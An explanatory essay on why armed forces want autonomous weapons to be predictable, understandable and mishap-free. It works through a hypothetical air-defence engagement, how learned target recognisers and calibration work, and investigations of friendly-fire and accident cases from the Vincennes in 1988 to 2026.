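# Interpretability, predictability and the avoidance of mishaps as design goals for military autonomous systems

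## What the three goals mean and why armed forces want them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have had some of these weapons for decades and are now adding learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules written by a programmer. Military planners want such weapons to be predictable and understandable, and to have few mishaps. Predictability is how well people can foresee a system's behaviour in given conditions. Understandability is how well a given person can grasp what the system does and why. Interpretability, the degree to which a human can follow a model's internal workings or outputs, is one way to achieve it. A mishap is any unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or loss.

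### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar detects an object flying low, 30 kilometres out and closing at 300 metres per second. The battery's software links successive radar returns into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and heading.

The software next classifies the object by comparing its track with stored profiles. A cruise missile and a friendly jet returning home both fly low, fast and straight, but the jet should answer a coded radio query. This check is part of combat identification, the process of telling hostile, friendly and neutral objects apart before firing, which also draws on flight plans, agreed air corridors and reports from other units. Suppose the object doesn't answer the query, and the software labels it a cruise missile.

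In one mode, the console displays a recommendation and the battery launches only if the operator presses a button. In another, it launches automatically unless the operator stops it.

Suppose the interceptor averages 900 metres per second and the commander wants it to meet the object no closer than 9 kilometres away. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, and the object covers 3 kilometres in that time, so it must launch by the time the object is 12 kilometres away, which is 60 seconds after detection. If tracking and classification take 15 seconds, the operator has 45 seconds to question the label, call another unit and act. Most of what the console displays during that time comes from the same software that produced the label, so the operator can easily fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

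If the object was a friendly jet with a broken transponder, the result is fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces. This can happen even if every other component works.

### Three degrees of autonomy

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts these weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This category includes the battery in its first mode, and homing missiles that steer themselves after launch, as long as a person picked the target. An operator-supervised system, such as the battery in its second mode, can select and engage targets by itself, but its operator can watch it and halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classes supervised systems as autonomous weapons, along with weapons that nobody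 is in a position to stop.

People outside the Pentagon often describe humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches those phrases to the semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous categories. It adds that the categories depend on the human's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. Even a fully autonomous weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can mean deciding where, when and why to use the weapon without manually controlling each shot.

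The same machine can therefore change category when its owner changes the rules for using it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, so in practice the Altius runs as a semi-autonomous weapon.

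Other cases are also hard to classify. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it, and the tanks scatter to seek cover before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether a human has still selected the targets if the swarm then hunts the tanks down one by one. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a different problem, which is that the software assigning targets to many drones may do the selecting, while the official concept of a "weapon" is still the drone. The analysis is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy, so it is safer to treat that question as open. It states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform,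 with Russia's V2U attack drone coming closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

The directive's term for accidental attacks, "unintended engagement", covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An operator who approves a shot at a mislabelled friendly jet intends, in a sense, to hit the dot on the screen, but does not intend to hit a friendly aircraft. The definition would be nearly useless if it excluded such cases. Many mishaps, such as a drone crashing on a runway, involve no engagement.

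An unintended engagement can also happen without a malfunction in the everyday sense. The Department of Defense uses "failure" for any inability of a system to perform as intended, and the causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, human error, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

### Predictable, understandable, or only one of the two

Officials and researchers use many overlapping terms here. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, finds that "transparency" is used to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. In 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried to clear up some of this confusion with a study. *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, described "significant ambiguity" about what the terms meant. The study itself, Holland Michel's *The Black Box,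 Unlocked* (2020), starts from the demands that an AI system should do what people expect and should do so for intelligible reasons. A weapon can have either of these properties without the other.

Predictability can mean that the technology consistently performs as well in use as it did in testing, or that a commander can tell what the weapon will strike in a particular operation. A weapon can be predictable in the first sense but not the second. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a drone that has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s. Even if it attacked a matching radar every time in tests, the commander might have no idea which radar it would attack on a given day, because that depends on who switches one on while the drone is overhead. Better engineering does little to reduce this uncertainty, but a smaller search area and a shorter flight reduce it a lot because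 they limit the number of things the weapon could encounter.

The Harpy's rule is also very easy to understand, but people may still be unable to predict what the weapon will do in use. The same can be true of a swarm of drones. Each drone might follow three short rules (keep your distance, stay with your neighbours, head for the goal), yet running the swarm may be the only way to find out where it will go as a whole.

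A system can also be predictable without being interpretable. A mine-detection dog's handler can know from long experience how often the dog is right, but have hardly any idea how it tells explosive from soil. The engineers of an image recogniser are in much the same position if it labels 98 of every 100 test pictures correctly, month after month, but they can't say which features it relies on.

Someone who doesn't know what a system's good record depends on can't tell when that record will stop being a guide to what the system will do, and with learned systems it often does. Article 36, a British campaign group, has made the stronger claim that users lose predictability without sufficient understanding of a system. The dog is a counterexample to that claim if taken strictly.

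Understandability also depends on who needs to understand the system. An engineer looking for the cause of a strange error wants to trace the model's internal workings. An operator with 45 seconds mostly wants to know what the system is about to do and whether it tends to fail in this kind of situation.

### How a learned recogniser works

Engineers begin with a large set of pictures that people have labelled: tank, truck, bus. The recogniser is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture's pixel values and gives out one raw score for each label. A standard formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to one:

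p(label) = e^(raw score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

If the raw scores are 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, the confidence scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

During training, the computer checks each answer against the human label and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the confidence score for the correct label. The penalty here is about 0.17 if the picture was of a tank and about 2.2 if it was of a truck. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The training includes no definition of a tank, so if most of the tanks in the collection stood on muddy ground, the recogniser may well learn to respond to mud, since doing so lowers the penalty as effectively as responding to a gun barrel.

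A confidence score of 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right only if the recogniser is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Engineers can check this by collecting all the test pictures that scored around 0.84 and counting the correct ones. But the scores only compare the labels on the list. Given a picture of a combine harvester, the recogniser will still produce three scores that add up to one, so it has to divide its confidence among tank, truck and bus, possibly giving one of them a high score.

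Somebody must also choose the score above which the weapon may attack. A higher threshold spares more harmless objects but misses more real targets. How much harm a given threshold causes depends on what the weapon encounters. Suppose a recogniser flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, and a commander sends it over a road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them enemy tanks. It will flag 19 tanks and about 20 other vehicles, so slightly more than half its flags are wrong. The same recogniser would rarely raise a false flag over a column made up almost entirely of tanks.

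All these figures depend on the images in use resembling those in training. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Snow, smoke, a new camera or a type of truck missing from the training data can cause it. An enemy can also cause it on purpose, for instance by welding metal cages onto tanks so that they no longer look like the tanks in the training images. Accuracy and calibration can then both fall sharply while the console still displays 0.84. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a position paper on AI-powered weapons, lists misclassification under unfamiliar conditions among their main dangers. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) traces unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes to the quality, availability and biases of the data.

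### The reasons planners give

The most basic reason is that commanders have to fit a weapon into a plan. If infantry will enter a valley at one o'clock, whoever sends an attack drone there at noon needs to be sure that it will have finished or left by then. The Department of Defense therefore wants testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that if it can't, it will break off or get input from the operator. This testing includes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the real task.

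The heads of a new Pentagon programme for buying autonomous systems made the same point more bluntly in an October 2026 letter, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They wrote that the systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. Setting this requirement does not ensure that anyone can check whether a system meets it. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) notes that AI makes errors even in fields that have long used it, and urges the Pentagon to develop better analytical tools before relying on AI in sensor and firing networks.

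Trust is another reason armed forces want these goals. Troops who have watched a system make a baffling mistake may switch it off or leave it in its most restrictive mode, and the army then loses the use of a capability it paid for. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) treat understanding as the starting point for trust, as the title of *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* suggests. The directive similarly requires a console that trained operators can readily understand, that gives transparent feedback on the system's status, and that makes clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. But more trust isn't always better. In the invented engagement, the operator trusted the label and shot down a friendly jet. Planners should want trust that rises and falls with how well the system performs in the conditions at hand.

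Armed forces also want to avoid fratricide, which kills people and destroys aircraft. When the dead are allies, it can also damage cooperation, because a partner that has lost a crew to a friendly battery has good reason to keep its aircraft away from that battery. The problem grows with the number of machines in the air. According to CSIS, Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and friend-or-foe identification was among the functions added to its battle-management software, Delta, as needs arose during the war. This is decent evidence that troops at the front, as well as headquarters, want to avoid hitting their own side.

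Planners also need to comply with the law of armed conflict, which forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military advantage. An attacker can't weigh harm that nobody can foresee. *AI, the Box, and the Black*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, asks whether an attack process is acceptable if nobody can predict its outcome or reliably determine whether it is proportionate. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that a lack of transparency can itself put a military in breach of the law. People disagree about how much foresight the law requires, but hardly anyone says it requires none.

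The last reason is that an accident can start or widen a war. A battery that shoots down a neutral country's airliner, or a drone that crosses a border and attacks the wrong convoy, gives another government a reason to retaliate for an attack nobody ordered. The 2025 position paper on regulation lists escalation through unpredictable outputs as one of the risks of AI-powered weapons.

Some planners still see autonomy as a way to prevent accidents. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated target identification, tracking and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Whether they do has to be established empirically.

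The official terms have also been changing. The 2023 directive calls for technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across US national security, calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, a list that does not include explainability. In the memorandum, reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, which is close to predictability of the technology. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones, so it bears directly on distribution shift. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

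The missing word should not be given too much weight. People need to understand a system to some degree to monitor and correct it, so controllability may still require some understandability. The memorandum also ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, but no revised text appears to be public yet.

The White House memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The older directive barely addresses this risk. A supplier's software update can change how a weapon behaves, as snow can, and the operator may have even less warning.

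### Predictable to one's own side, and not to the enemy

An enemy can learn to predict a weapon that its owner can predict perfectly. If a battery ignores everything that flies slower than a certain speed, the enemy will send something slower. If a drone attacks only radars that are transmitting, the enemy will switch its radars off or set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy. The Department of Defense's standard accounts for this by requiring the weapon to function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures.

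Secrecy helps while it lasts, but every engagement gives the enemy some information. Secrecy also keeps out allies and outside experts who might spot a flaw.

A more robust answer is to be predictable about some things and unpredictable about others. Suppose a drone can reach its target by a northern or a southern route, and the enemy has one gun to place. The drone gets through 90% of the time on the unguarded route and 30% of the time on the guarded one. If it always flies north, the enemy will learn this and put the gun there. If it picks either route with equal probability each time, it gets through 60% of the time wherever the gun is (half of 90% plus half of 30%). Its commander can't predict which route it will take on a given day, but does know that it will take one of two approved routes, what its overall chances are, and that it won't attack anything outside the target area.

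So the limits can stay fixed and known to the owner while the tactics inside them vary. Runtime assurance is an engineering technique that fits this idea. A simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. However, an enemy can also learn a fixed limit and exploit it. For example, if a drone never fires within 500 metres of a hospital, the enemy can protect its launchers by parking them within that distance.

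Fast updates are another response to an enemy who adapts, but they can also make a system less predictable. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that the algorithms in AI-enabled weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. This lets engineers quickly counter a new decoy or correct a dangerous behaviour. But after an update, an operator who spent months learning how a system behaves may be working with a somewhat different one.

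### What safeguards cost in speed

Some safeguards slow the engagement itself. In the invented case, a rule requiring the operator to get confirmation from a second unit might use 30 of the 45 available seconds. That delay is probably tolerable when one object is approaching, but if ten arrive together, it would probably result in the airfield being hit.

American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, reflects this pressure. The text isn't public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisions a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises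 serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, a statement about current systems that doesn't contradict the doctrine's forecast.

Other safeguards slow down fielding. Tests and reviews take months, and a design can go out of date in that time. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this complaint when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." CSIS also argues that indefinite caution is not neutral, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. This is a reasonable argument against waiting but a weaker one against testing, and CSIS itself wants experiments in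 training exercises to start now, with systematic evaluation of where the systems fail.

The directive accepts a trade-off in how it defines failure. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A battery that never fires will never shoot down a friendly jet, but it will also let every cruise missile through to the airfield, endangering the people there.

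## What investigations of past unintended engagements found

In the invented engagement above, an air-defence battery shot down a friendly jet whose transponder had failed. Something very similar happened over Kuwait in 2003, and a British board of inquiry worked out how. Governments have also investigated other unintended engagements, most of them involving air defences, where armed forces have for decades let software track and label targets.

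### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missile control. Aegis tracks aircraft, but people have to identify them, and the ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one.

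Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had unusually good evidence because the Aegis system had recorded the airliner's position, speed, altitude and transponder replies second by second. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares those recordings with the crew's testimony.

The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner, Flight 655, took off at 06:47 GMT from an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and heading towards the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The sailor in charge of identification checked the timetable of commercial flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes after its scheduled time.

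The airliner's transponder was correctly sending a code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw another reply on a separate box, in the military Mode II, with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced an F-14. The box queries aircraft only within a range window that the operator sets by hand, and the window doesn't follow the aircraft selected on his screen. The supervisor had set the window over Bandar Abbas, and the weather that morning was carrying radio signals unusually far. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it plausible that the box had picked up a military aircraft parked at the airport there, though nobody could verify this. The main Aegis computers never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

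Another operator then put the F-14 label on the large screens at the front of the room. The crew addressed some warnings to an "Iranian F-14" on a military frequency. On the civilian distress frequency, they addressed an "unknown aircraft" and gave its course and speed. Fogarty's team found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was trying to reach. One officer saw the track slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the report. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because his ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter.

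The crew's final error was about the airliner's altitude. The recordings show it climbing steadily, through about 11,000 feet at 16 nautical miles and nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. But in about the last minute a petty officer called out that it was descending, and several others remembered it at about 7,800 feet, diving and accelerating to 445 knots, when its actual speed was about 380 knots. Rogers gave the order to fire just after 06:54, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

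A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical services suggested that "scenario fulfillment" could explain how trained people reported the opposite of what their consoles displayed. In scenario fulfillment, someone under stress who is already convinced of a story rejects data that don't fit. The displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens that the captain, Rogers, used couldn't show altitude in real time. The correct altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles, which Rogers habitually left to his operators. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers had a readout directly in front of him but didn't look at it. Rogers instead heard a colleague shout an incorrect altitude.

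About 18 nautical miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew thought the plane was an airliner carrying pilgrims, and the captain decided that it posed no threat. The comparison is imperfect, because the airliner wasn't flying towards the Sides and the Sides wasn't exchanging fire with speedboats, but it suggests that the right answer could be reached from the available data.

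Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He found no negligence, and he held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and he censured the air-warfare officer for passing it on unchecked. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one report would have been decisive in so little time. On his advice, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered the censure withdrawn.

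When parts of the findings leaked, Time summarized the verdict in the title of its article, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. The title describes the verdict fairly, but it separates human error from machine design too sharply. Engineers had designed a range window that did not follow the operator to a new track, and large screens that did not show altitude. Crowe defended Aegis but recommended that the large screens indicate whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Carlucci also promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

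### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile-defence system made up of a radar, a control station and launchers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews were not generally tasked with shooting at aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot crews nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

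The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March after a mission over Iraq. Its crew had checked their transponder switches at the appropriate times. As the pilot began his descent, the Patriot battery's software compared the aircraft's flight path with its stored criteria and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The operators queried the track and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men instantly.

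The British board of inquiry found that the aircraft was mislabelled because the classification criteria were so broad that a descending jet could meet them (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew had complied with the rules of engagement, which the board considered too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

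The missing reply had more than one cause. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. There were procedures for flying home with a dead transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was dead. The transponder could also reply in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery didn't have the Mode 1 codes loaded, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board described this as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from other units, not that a weapon was selecting its own targets.

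The operators were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and hadn't prepared them to recognise false alarms. The board found that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. They had no reason to expect that, and if the label had been right, waiting could have killed them.

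The software's behaviour was predictable in the sense that anyone who compared its criteria with the planned descent could have seen the danger in advance. But nobody had made that comparison, and the people who wrote the flight procedures hadn't taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

Less is publicly known about the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The main official source is an unclassified summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. According to the summary, Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry established that the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American fighter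 attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The panel called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft were also flying, making some 41,000 sorties. The United States had deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and four allies another 22, although the panel elsewhere gives the total as 60. The panel estimated that, with so many units and flights, a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions.

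At that scale even a very reliable system is likely to make fatal mistakes. Suppose there were two million such occasions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending in a wrongful launch. The expected number of wrongful launches would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why a test with a few hundred friendly flights and no errors would have given little reassurance.

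The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted transponder system, Mode IV, "performed very poorly", and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness already seen in many training exercises. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to examine each track, but it was poorly suited to a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

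The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make it possible. The Tornado case shows why those supporting changes matter. The operators who fired on the Tornado already controlled the launch. A second approval button would have helped them little if the console still displayed a missile symbol, the aircraft's transponder still gave no reply, and they were still trained to trust both.

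### The South African gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned at the South African Army's training centre in Lohatla, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, later told reporters that a board of inquiry led by a retired major general had found a mechanical failure on gun number 124. The connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and the selector for hand or motor operation had broken. A technical committee also found that a pin had failed on a 35 mm gun in another country.

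The board's finding points to a broken part, and nothing in it suggests that software mistook soldiers for aircraft. Better target recognition or a clearer explanation on a console would therefore not have protected the soldiers. A physical stop that kept the gun's barrel from swinging towards people might have helped, as might news of the pin failure abroad, if it had reached the right engineers in time.

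### USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18 over the Red Sea

On 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting, the Harry S. Truman. The jet was returning with others from a strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement that had been firing at ships. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the cruiser launched two missiles after mistaking the jet for an incoming missile. The Navy's summary lists no deaths or major injuries.

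The cruiser nearly hit a second F/A-18. According to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubiratã Online, the crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire. If so, a fault in a single aircraft, such as a dead transponder, is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The Navy released its investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the 152-page document describes a rapid series of missteps, as well as a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's own summary, carried by Seawaves, emphasizes people, citing too few chances for the cruiser to train with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think a colleague or superior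 is making a mistake.

In 1988 an officer told Captain Rogers that the track might be a commercial aircraft, but Rogers ended the exchange by raising his hand. A crew member can challenge a captain effectively only if he has information that contradicts the captain's picture of the situation and the captain has time to listen. Training can make both more likely, and so can a display that puts contradictory evidence where the captain will see it.

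Investigators judged the captain much more harshly than Rogers had been judged in 1988. They found his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent and criticised overreliance on systems, according to *Navy Reports Fault Training, Maintenance and Leadership in USS Truman Mishaps*, a summary of heavily redacted documents by the aggregator Particle.news. Crowe had written that Rogers, given what was in his mind, had no other prudent course. The two verdicts can't establish that one captain behaved worse than the other, since the threats, evidence and reviewing officers were different.

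### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, local time, during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command called it "an apparent friendly fire incident" in a statement quoted in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Central Command said the shootdown happened during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, as JNS also reported in *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*. In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*, Valduga (2026) relays Congressional Research Service figures that count the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

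Central Command said it was still investigating the cause. Its statement did not mention the type of weapon or whether an automatic mode was on, so the incident can't yet count as evidence for or against automation. Neither can the crash of an American F-16 into the Strait of Hormuz in December. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Central Command was investigating whether friendly fire had brought the jet down.

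### Comparing the causes

The table leaves out the 2003 F/A-18, because the public summary doesn't separate its causes from those of the other Patriot incidents.

| Cause | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | Oerlikon, 2007 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Crew called an airliner an F-14 | Software labelled a jet an anti-radiation missile | None reported | Crew took a jet for an incoming missile |
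| Identification signals | Airliner replied correctly; crew linked a stray military reply to it | Jet's transponder failed; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Not relevant | Not explained in the Navy's summary |
| Displays and information | Large screens lacked altitude | Battery lacked the wider air picture; cockpit gave no fault warning | Not relevant | Failed equipment contributed |
| Training and supervision | Senior officer didn't check reports against his console | Crew learned to trust the system, not to spot false alarms | Not the reported cause | Too little joint training; too little challenge from the crew |
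| Mechanical or electrical fault | None found in Aegis | Probable transponder power failure | Broken connection in the gun's traverse mechanism | Failed equipment contributed |

The clearest contrast is between the Vincennes and Tornado incidents. The Vincennes crew misinterpreted correctly recorded data, whereas the Patriot crew accepted an incorrect label from the software. No general rule about how much to trust the machine can fix both problems, since more trust might have saved the airliner and less might have saved the Tornado. The operators needed to see which information was reliable, such as a recorded altitude, and which was a guess, such as a label based on broad criteria and a missing reply.

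Human approval was also not enough to prevent the Vincennes, Tornado and Gettysburg engagements, since a person decided to fire in each case. On the Vincennes, that person got his information from colleagues who shared the same mistaken belief, and the crew were biased towards a story they had told one another. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case got most of their information from the system that had made the mistake. This looks like automation bias, although an accident report can't isolate it as an experiment can.

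A missing transponder reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when friendly transponders often fail and many friendly aircraft are nearby. In 2003 there were many friendly aircraft, and exercises had already shown that Mode IV was unreliable. The software's criteria still treated a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile.

### The limits of accident reports

Investigators usually start with a disaster, so their reports rarely include cases in which the same weakness did no harm. There are a few exceptions. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report on the Vincennes, another American ship, USS Halyburton, ordered a British Airways flight in June 1988 to make a turn that nearly caused a collision with another airliner. The near miss involving the second jet over the Red Sea is on record because it happened alongside a shootdown. Without a full count of near misses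 and of the times crews correctly held their fire, nobody can determine from these reports how often a system fails or whether a human crew would do better without it.

It is also hard to tell how much each listed cause mattered. The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and several look necessary. For instance, a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown. But the board couldn't rerun the night with one factor changed at a time. Even from the excellent Vincennes recordings, analysts couldn't extract the console actions of the captain and the air-warfare officer. Accident theory addresses whether accidents with so many interacting causes are avoidable at all.

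Most of the investigators worked for an interested party. In 1988 an American admiral, Fogarty, investigated the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by an American ship, the USS Vincennes. Crowe, who reviewed the findings, had already given the public an account of the incident. He had said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. An internal inquiry can therefore correct its own side's story, but it may still give some matters too little attention. For example, the ship's recorded warnings had placed it in international waters, while *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from the American diplomatic history association ADST, places it in Iranian territorial waters.

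Other evidence never reaches investigators or the public. Fogarty asked for the wreckage and flight recorder through diplomatic channels but had to finish without them. A table in the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists difficulty in getting compatible technical data from the United States as one of the problems in friendly-fire inquiries. The Tornado board, by contrast, praised the US Army's cooperation. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot remains classified, so outsiders can't check how its panel weighed the three shortfalls.

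These cases also provide almost no evidence about learned systems. The findings about isolated crews, missing signals and hurried supervision probably apply to them, because people would still have to supervise the new software under similar pressure. The findings about misclassification apply less well. The Tornado board could examine the criteria behind the wrong label and conclude that they were too broad, but with a learned recogniser the investigators would have had no such criteria to read. A perfect recording could have shown them the system's input and the label it assigned, but not why it assigned that label or how many other friendly jets it would mistake for missiles.

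## Whether complex weapons can be made safe in theory

The British board listed eight factors behind the loss of the Tornado, several of which would probably have been harmless alone. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will always produce disasters of this kind, however carefully people run them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

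### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's argument depends on a system being both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly sets off the next, with little slack to stop it. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, so anyone can see which will fall next. A large office is complex but loosely coupled, so a lost form usually sits somewhere until a clerk notices it. A system with both properties can fail in a way nobody imagined before anyone works out what is happening.

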